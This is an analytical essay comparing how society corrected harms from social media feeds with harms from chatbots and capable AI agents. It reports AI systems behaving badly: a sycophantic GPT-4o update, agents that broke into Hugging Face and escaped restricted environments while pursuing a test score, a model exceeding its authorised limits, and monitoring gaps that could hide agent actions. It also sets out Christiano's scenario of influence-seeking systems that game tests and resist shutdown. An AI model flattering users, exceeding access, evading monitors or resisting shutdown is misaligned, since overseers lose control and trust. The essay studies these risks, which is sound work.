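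Setting limits for chatbots may be harder, however. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University points out that nobody can simply copy the two-hour limit in Meta's settlement, because teenagers also use chatbots for tutoring and homework. In a Pew Research Center survey, 64% of American teenagers said they had used chatbots, and about 12% had turned to them for emotional support or advice. A time limit would cut off both a student studying for an exam and one who had stopped talking to her friends.

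State legislators have also moved sooner. The lawsuits against Character.AI prompted California politicians to pass new chatbot safety bills within two years of Garcia's complaint, whereas they took about three years after Haugen's disclosures to restrict personalised feeds for minors. Congress is slower. Bills on children's privacy, chatbots and AI toys have passed Senate subcommittees with bipartisan support but are still far from becoming law.

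### Do chatbot companies optimize engagement?

The lawyers in the October suits allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to maximise engagement. OpenAI says it trains on a mixture of signals, some of which, such as correctness and safety, have nothing to do with how long people stay. But the April update did bring a form of engagement into training, because a thumbs-up is much the same as a like. OpenAI also looks at thumbs ratings and usage patterns when it decides whether to launch a model, and Facebook's repairs often failed at that stage.

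OpenAI's business model has also moved closer to that of a social media company. ChatAI's *OpenAI Pulls GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and More in Major ChatGPT Model Shift* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced advertisements on ChatGPT's Free and Go plans in February 2026. Before that, OpenAI paid for the computing power behind each free user's message and earned nothing directly from it. With advertisements, it can earn more from a longer conversation.

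Subscriptions don't remove the temptation to please users either. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers, and it says their feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offer controls for warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe the later GPT-5.3 Instant as directly reflecting user feedback on tone, relevance and conversational flow.

Feedback of this kind has legitimate uses, and a model can be warm without being dishonest. OpenAI has taken steps that a company seeking only to maximise engagement would avoid, such as retiring a model that its most devoted users loved and moving emotional conversations to other models. Character.AI stopped offering teenagers open-ended conversations. The incentive to increase engagement has therefore not yet overridden everything else, though it is more likely to do so at a company that depends on advertising and is no longer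 in the news.

In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google (2026) argue that the problem isn't limited to any one company's metrics. The usual methods of training chatbots, they say, optimize for how satisfied people are in the moment, on the assumption that this is a good proxy for what benefits them over time. They call this alignment myopia. They see a warning in recommender systems, whose makers moved on from clicks to long-term value but mostly measured that value by whether people kept coming back.

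OpenAI's promise to weigh long-term satisfaction could fail in the same way. If a lonely man talks to a chatbot every evening for a year and rates it highly throughout, his ratings and return visits would suggest success even if he had gradually stopped seeing his friends. Denton and colleagues want developers to measure effects on people's thinking, relationships, emotions and sense of control over their lives.

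### Harms that take longer to appear

Denton and colleagues review evidence that these effects exist but present no new experiment. In one set of studies, sycophantic AI made people less inclined to see their own responsibility in a conflict and less willing to repair the relationship. People may like such answers and rate them highly, while the company never sees the damage to their friendships. Other research found benefits, including less loneliness among people who already had a moderate number of social ties. A chatbot's effect probably depends a good deal on who uses it and for what.

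Another study they cite followed cancer specialists who used AI for a year. Their productivity rose at first, but their expertise gradually eroded. Denton and colleagues observe that people need this expertise to review an AI system's output. Losing it would make the system's mistakes harder to spot, which is closer to gradual loss of control than anything in the April episode. User ratings may not reveal the problem, because a doctor who used AI to clear her backlog would have good reason to give it a thumbs-up.

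Effects on people are hard to attribute to chatbots for the same reasons they are hard to attribute to feeds. A chatbot is one influence among many in someone's life, and studies that follow people for months are expensive and cover few of them. Denton and colleagues add that the evidence usually arrives after a company has finished developing a model, and rarely affects how it trains the next one. For example, OpenAI's research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its launch process in April 2025.

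Even with good evidence, people would still disagree about values. Denton and colleagues concede that putting a person's long-term welfare ahead of what she asks for can be paternalistic, and that people hold different views of a good life. OpenAI says it wants to treat "adults like adults". That principle gives it a respectable reason to give adults whatever they enjoy, which is also good for its revenue.

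### Who can check a private conversation?

Journalists and researchers who examined social media feeds could see what the platforms recommended. Belli points out that anyone can collect what a social media algorithm shows around public accounts, but only the user and the company see a chatbot conversation. To study real conversations, outsiders have to persuade users to donate them, which is slow and expensive.

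Belli thinks the law does little to make up for this. He calls the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 the most meaningful rules on testing AI, but says both rely mainly on companies assessing themselves. The company chooses the method, defines the harmful behaviour and publishes the result, and nobody outside has to confirm it. He contrasts this with European food law, which defines what is safe and has national authorities take their own samples.

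Belli may be too pessimistic in one respect. Researchers cannot easily see another person's social media feed, but they can ask a new chatbot the same thousand questions they asked its predecessor. An outside team could have measured sycophancy this way before April 2025, and such tests would make steady drift easier to notice.

These tests of ChatGPT have three limitations. OpenAI says that a user's stored memories can make sycophancy worse in some cases, but a researcher's new account has none. ChatGPT can also switch models during an emotional conversation, so testers may not know which model they are measuring. Wu also notes that OpenAI never released a fixed copy of the later version of GPT-4o for programmers. After February 2026, outsiders could no longer test the model that people had protested to keep, so the dispute over how harmful it was will be hard to settle.

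### How the two records compare

The clearest differences are in timing.

| Problem | Clock starts | Response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clickbait on YouTube | 2011: the company understands the problem | 2012: it ranks by watch time | About a year |
| Flattery in GPT-4o | 24 April 2025: OpenAI begins releasing the update | 29 April 2025: it finishes restoring the old version | 5 days |
| Teenagers on Instagram | 2021: the press publishes Haugen's documents | 2024: Meta introduces teen accounts | About 3 years |
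| Teenagers on ChatGPT | 2025: Raine's parents sue | August 2026: OpenAI introduces teen accounts | About a year |
| Teenagers on Character.AI | October 2024: Garcia sues | Autumn 2025: the company ends open-ended chat for under-18s | About a year |

Chatbot companies have been better at noticing problems than social media companies were, especially when a model changes abruptly and millions of people talk to it every day. They learned of the harms to teenagers later, mostly through families and lawyers. The causes of harm have been easier to identify only where a single update was to blame. OpenAI and Raine's parents disagree about what caused his death, and researchers have barely begun to study how chatbots affect whole professions or societies.

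Chatbot companies have made repairs faster than social media companies did, and some repairs lost them users or goodwill, which counts against the pessimist's claim that companies make only repairs that sacrifice little. Keeping repairs in place is the weakest step so far. The companies could reverse every response in the table, so none ended the response lag, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days of first removing it because customers complained. California's new bills may provide a binding remedy for some harms to minors, but adults who use chatbots have nothing comparable to the outside auditor in Meta's settlement.

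Even a faster response may come too late to prevent dependence. The companies acted about three times as fast for teenagers as Meta did, but GPT-4o's users became attached in little more than a year, and 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week less than two and a half years after its launch. If dependence on chatbots and the response to it both develop three times as fast as they did for feeds, the time available for correction shrinks by two thirds, and a law that would have been two years late would still be eight months late.

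## Would the same kinds of correction work on more capable AI?

ChatGPT mostly answers one person at a time. AI companies now also build agents, AI systems that pursue a goal through many steps of their own, such as writing and running programs. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Baker Botts, calls this the most notable of a wave of autonomous security breaches.

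Ranking software could not have done this, because it only scores and sorts what people have posted. A society that had learned to correct its feeds might therefore still fail to correct agents. It might also do better with agents than with feeds, since a break-in is much easier to see than a slow change in what people believe.

### Where capable AI differs from a feed

| Feature | Feeds | Capable AI | Which reading it helps |
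|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the harm | Users see what annoys them, but hardly anyone can see an effect on a whole society | Break-ins leave victims and records, while a slow transfer of decisions to software leaves neither | Optimistic for break-ins, pessimistic for the slow transfer |
| How fast the system changes | Companies adjust the weights often but have kept the same basic method since the 2010s | The length of task that AI can complete has recently doubled about every four months | Pessimistic |
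| How many parts of society it runs | What people read and watch, and some of politics as a result | Potentially companies, public offices, armies and culture at the same time | Pessimistic, except where strong regulators already exist |
| Whether it can plan or hide its behaviour | No | To some degree already | Pessimistic |
| Who benefits from leaving it alone | Platforms, advertisers and successful creators | AI companies, the firms that use AI and governments that compete with one another | Mostly pessimistic |

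The Hugging Face break-in had a date, a victim and a record of what the agents did. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and by 20 July, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI had found that its own agents had probably carried it out. Researchers still disagree about the effects of social media feeds after more than a decade. However, The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and some of them may not have known about it until then. If decisions passed to software slowly, there would be no incident to report.

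Capable AI will reach more parts of society than social media feeds did, but some of those parts are better prepared. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the aviation industry has had to meet existing safety standards when using AI, mainly because regulators can punish companies that don't. In finance, new rules halted trading when prices moved too sharply after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. Social media feeds developed without a comparable regulator.

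The same breadth means more people would lose from a correction. When Meta agreed to limit teenagers' hours, few other companies suffered. If a government ordered AI companies to switch off a widely used model, every hospital, bank and ministry that relied on it would have a reason to object. Break-ins are again an exception, because their victims include companies with lawyers and political influence that a lonely teenager on Instagram lacks.

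### Systems that plan

Rohin Shah, who doubted the evidence that feeds cause harm, also doubted that work on feeds would help much with AI alignment. He thought the core of the alignment problem is that an AI system deliberately acts and plans in situations nobody has seen before, which recommender systems do not do.

If he is right, neither optimists nor pessimists can use Facebook's record of failures and repairs to predict how well people will control a system that plans. But his objection applies less to the lessons about people. Whether managers will accept a loss of revenue, or legislators will act before scientists agree, does not depend on whether the software makes plans. The first half of Christiano's story doesn't depend on planning either, because the damage there comes from ordinary optimization of poor proxies.

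LessWrong writer Donald Hobson objects that patches for one product do not transfer to another. Facebook could set the weight of an angry reaction to zero, but a chatbot has no such weight to change. The OpenAI update that made ChatGPT flatter its users supports his objection. YouTube had learned by 2012 that clicks were a poor guide to what viewers wanted, but OpenAI still trained a model on thumbs-up ratings in 2025.

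Some responses to social media did transfer to AI, though. Lawyers reused the design claims that had worked against Meta, and OpenAI introduced accounts for teenagers sooner than Instagram had. People seem to carry over ways of finding and contesting harms more easily than the fixes themselves, so a short list of fixes that showed people getting faster at correcting harms would be stronger evidence for optimism than a long list of successful fixes to feeds.

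Christiano describes a harder case in the second part of *What failure looks like*. Machine learning tries out enormous numbers of possible behaviours and keeps the ones that score well in training. This process might produce a system that seeks influence for its own purposes, which would score well because pleasing its trainers is a good way to gain influence. Christiano thinks this could easily happen by default, because many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, while the goal its developers intended is a narrow target. He also gives a reason for hope. Developers improve systems gradually, so they might get one that roughly does the right thing before any system is sophisticated enough to exploit its training.

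People could test AI systems for influence-seeking and remove those that show it, but Christiano warns that this works only while the testers understand more than the systems they test.

| | Test catches 9 of the 10 | Test catches 1 of the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that pass | 91 | 99 |
| Influence-seeking systems among them | 1 | 9 |
| Share of passing systems that seek influence | 1.1% | 9.1% |

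If the systems learn to recognise the test, the share falls only from 10% to 9.1%, so passing means almost nothing. The company could still truthfully announce that every system it released had passed.

The people who ran social media feeds sometimes resisted correction, but the feeds themselves never did. In Christiano's account, AI systems could. An automated police system, for example, might defend itself when officials tried to shut it down. In the worst case, many automated systems fail together during a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack, when people need them most. Loss of control could also happen quietly, if military leaders gave an order one day and found that the systems ignored it.

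Christiano expects people to understand the danger in general but to disagree about its size, so they may not adopt an expensive remedy until they get a clear warning. He adds that if they are good at stopping small failures, they may never have a medium-sized one to warn them. Correcting small harms, which the optimistic reading counts as progress, could then leave people unprepared for a large one.

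Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception by AI systems as an engineering problem. They argue that better AI also helps detect deception, that developers can examine a system's internal workings, and that other defences, such as ordinary computer security, remain if detection fails. They also think organisations test new systems on small tasks before trusting them with large ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before letting it run a factory.

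The two sides disagree about whether testers will keep their advantage. Christiano thinks once AI systems can outthink people, testers will need their own AI, which may have the same fault. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people using AI tools to keep up.

### Institutions that need people

Even if no AI system ever seeks power, people could lose control because companies and governments stop needing them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on people to work, pay taxes, serve in armies and staff offices. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

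In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies make what people want because people have money, mostly from working. If AI could do nearly all work more cheaply, that money would go elsewhere. Governments would also depend less on their citizens and could listen to them less. Kulveit and colleagues compare them to states that live on oil revenue.

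Suppose a government collects 100 billion dollars a year, 75 billion from taxes on people's wages and spending and 25 billion from companies. If it passes a harsh law that leads a tenth of its people to emigrate or stop working, it loses 7.5 billion. Now suppose AI has moved most income to companies, and the government collects 20 billion from people and 80 billion from companies. The same law costs it only 2 billion. People can still vote against the government, but they have lost much of their financial leverage over it.

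The history of social media makes this argument more concrete. People in ordinary jobs did much of the correcting, among them Facebook's data scientists, Haugen, state attorneys general and jurors. If software had done the data scientists' work, Facebook could have chosen whether that software ever objected.

Kulveit and colleagues think that using healthy institutions to correct unhealthy ones often just moves the problem elsewhere. If people lose their wages to AI and the state supports them with taxes on AI companies, their incomes recover, but they now depend on a state that no longer depends on them. A state that protects its citizens from manipulative AI culture also gains power over what they see. China's rules on recommendation algorithms already give its government some of this power.

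Kulveit and colleagues suggest remedies that include human oversight of critical decisions and taxes on AI-generated revenue. They expect these to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a rule costs a company, the more the company gains by getting around it, and countries that hold back may fall behind. They do not think anyone has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual loss of control to AI.

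In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that such scenarios leave out opposition, since all the feedback loops Kulveit and colleagues describe make matters worse. People act on their interpretation of events, sometimes before the events occur. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, because customers withdraw their money. The expectation of powerful AI could likewise provoke a political upheaval that changes how AI develops. He calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

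Jedlička is right that people organise against technologies they fear, as 47 American states did against Meta. Kulveit and colleagues also consider whether people would notice the change and coordinate to stop it, but they argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. Jedlička and Kulveit's group therefore disagree mainly about how strong the opposition would be. The response to social media is mixed evidence, because governments acted despite the companies' lobbying, but took years and mostly left the ranking of adults' feeds alone. Even if Jedlička is right, he expects opposition to bring conflict and sudden reversals, which would not necessarily leave people with more control.

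### Whether slow adoption leaves time

Narayanan and Kapoor think people will remain necessary and the change will take decades. They distinguish inventing new AI methods from making products and from people adopting those products. Methods can improve quickly while adoption stays slow, because organisations have to change how they work. Electricity's productivity benefits took nearly forty years to appear after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little until they rearranged whole factories around production lines.

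Safety concerns slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor collected about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting outcomes such as whether they will commit a crime. Most relied on statistical techniques that are decades old. The company Epic sold hospitals a more complex tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but it missed two thirds of cases. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help to give an early warning.

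They also cite a study from August 2024, which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. That share has probably grown since. Still, if dependence at work takes thirty years to set in, even a correction that took nine years would come in time.

In the same essay, Narayanan and Kapoor respond to the fear that people will become unnecessary. They expect more and more jobs to consist of specifying what AI should do and checking that it has done so, as factory workers now supervise machines. They think markets will mostly bring this about, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. Kulveit and colleagues instead expect companies with strict human oversight to lose to companies that give it up.

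Which prediction comes true may depend on who pays for the mistakes. Self-driving car companies pay for their crashes, while Facebook paid little for hostile posts. Narayanan and Kapoor will probably be right where the company using AI bears the losses from its errors. Where the errors harm customers or society as a whole instead, a company can profit from reducing oversight until a law makes it pay.

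One critique of the essay, *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), concedes that AI may spread slowly but rejects the idea that it is merely a tool. The July break-in gives this objection some weight. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's risks come mainly from its use, not its development, but OpenAI's agents did harm during testing, without needing to be adopted. The break-in also counts against their point about testing, because the failure happened in a test and reached an outside company. But OpenAI responded as they would predict, by stopping and by strengthening its controls.

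A second critic, in *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, points to an interview in which Narayanan seems to describe chief executives handing most of their big decisions to AI. If that reading is fair, executives would keep their titles while AI steered their companies, which is close to gradual loss of control even if it takes decades. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that an executive who can overrule the AI is still in charge. But she would need to know enough to recognise when it was wrong, and that ability may fade, as the cancer specialists' expertise did after a year of using AI.

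A reviewer for Jotwell, a website where legal scholars review new work, adds that the essay's argument does not extend to laws against present harms, such as deepfakes and lost jobs. Slow adoption is therefore no reason to delay those laws. Consumers have adopted AI much faster than workplaces have, so people could come to depend on it early for companionship and advice and late for medicine or aviation.

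### What a year's delay would mean

Adoption determines how soon people depend on AI, but the systems themselves may change while people are still deciding what to do about them. If capability doubles every *d* months and a remedy takes *L* months, the system that the remedy finally reaches will be more capable than the one that caused concern by a factor of

2^(L/d).

If the doubling time is four months, a one-year delay spans three doublings, so the factor is 2³ = 8. The table applies the same formula to three delays from the history of social media feeds and chatbots.

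| Response time | Example | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Raine's parents sue OpenAI, and it introduces teen accounts | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 2 years 10 months | American states sue Meta and reach a settlement | 362 times | 29 times |
| 4 years 3 months | The press publishes Haugen's documents, and Australia sets a minimum age | About 6,900 times | 156 times |

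The four-month figure comes from a measure by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) estimated a doubling time of about 4.2 months for the version of this measure that requires 80% success. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, gives roughly four months in *When AI builds itself* (2026). The seven-month figure is METR's estimate for 2019 to 2025, from *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

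These numbers assume that the trend continues, which is little more than a guess over several years. If a model can complete a 16-hour task today and its time horizon grew 6,900-fold, it would complete a task that takes a person about 55 working years. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few long tasks, and the best models have already reached that range. A model that completes tasks eight times as long also doesn't do eight times as much damage. As Narayanan and Kapoor would point out, the measure doesn't capture how many people use the model or what they let it do.

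The calculation is still useful for comparing kinds of remedy. If regulators can cope with a system twice as capable as the one they studied, they have four months to act at the faster rate and seven at the slower one, and hardly any law passes that quickly. Rules about particular features, such as Meta's settlement terms on autoplay and notifications, would go out of date quickly if the product kept changing. A rule that companies must let an outside auditor inspect whatever system they are currently running would last longer, because it doesn't depend on the system's design.

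### What happened after the 2026 break-ins

The July break-in was close to the medium-sized warning that Christiano feared might never come. METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages without permission, and that about 700 had joined the attack. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), METR judged that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would score them. The incident therefore looks more like proxy failure than a bid for power, although agents pursuing a score still broke into another company.

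OpenAI acted within weeks. On 18 August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it restarted its largest planned run on 28 August. On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused again for 11 days and resumed on 1 October.

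OpenAI used the second pause for a more thorough test, in which teams of its agents tried to break out of their restricted environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and communicate across barriers. OpenAI says it fixed these flaws and found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This doesn't rule out a route that is harder to exploit.

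The exercise supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI helps defenders, since the agents found holes that OpenAI's staff had missed. It also shows the dependence that worries Christiano, because OpenAI now relies partly on AI agents to test whether it can contain AI agents. Outsiders have checked only some of the result. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times notes that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

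Both pauses were short. At a doubling time of four months, 11 days is less than a tenth of a doubling, and rival companies could keep working. OpenAI made a larger sacrifice when it shelved the public release of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). Zuckerberg, by comparison, would not accept a material loss of engagement to limit chains of reshares. Fear of lawsuits may have influenced OpenAI as much as concern for safety, but the optimistic reading relies on that kind of pressure.

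In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Meta and TikTok face the same problem in competing for teenagers' time. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. Despite its weaker pledge, by the end of August it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

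So the company paused without a general pledge to do so. But the pauses at both companies lasted days or weeks, and neither company is known to have lost its lead because of them. No AI company has yet had to make the harder decision of whether to stop for many months while a rival continues.

The American government responded with a voluntary agreement, which President Trump called "morally binding". On 29 September, he and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord carries no penalties, puts no agency in charge of compliance, and does not specify what the auditors must test.

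The companies have since accepted deadlines. After a White House meeting on 3 December, they agreed to hire an outside auditor and form an internal team by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the January date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Unlike Meta's settlement with the states, the accord does not give the auditor access to company data or let a court enforce its terms. A separate group of officials, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation in October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

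The response lag for the July break-in had therefore not ended almost five months later. At a doubling time of four months, AI capability would have more than doubled by then. A binding remedy could come sooner than through a new law, because the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, has opened an investigation into several AI companies. Baker Botts expects the commission to compel documents and testimony about possibly unfair or deceptive practices. New Mexico and the other states used similar consumer protection laws against Meta. The accord has no penalty for a company that breaks a promise, but if the company has told the public that it kept the promise, the commission might be able to treat that as deception.
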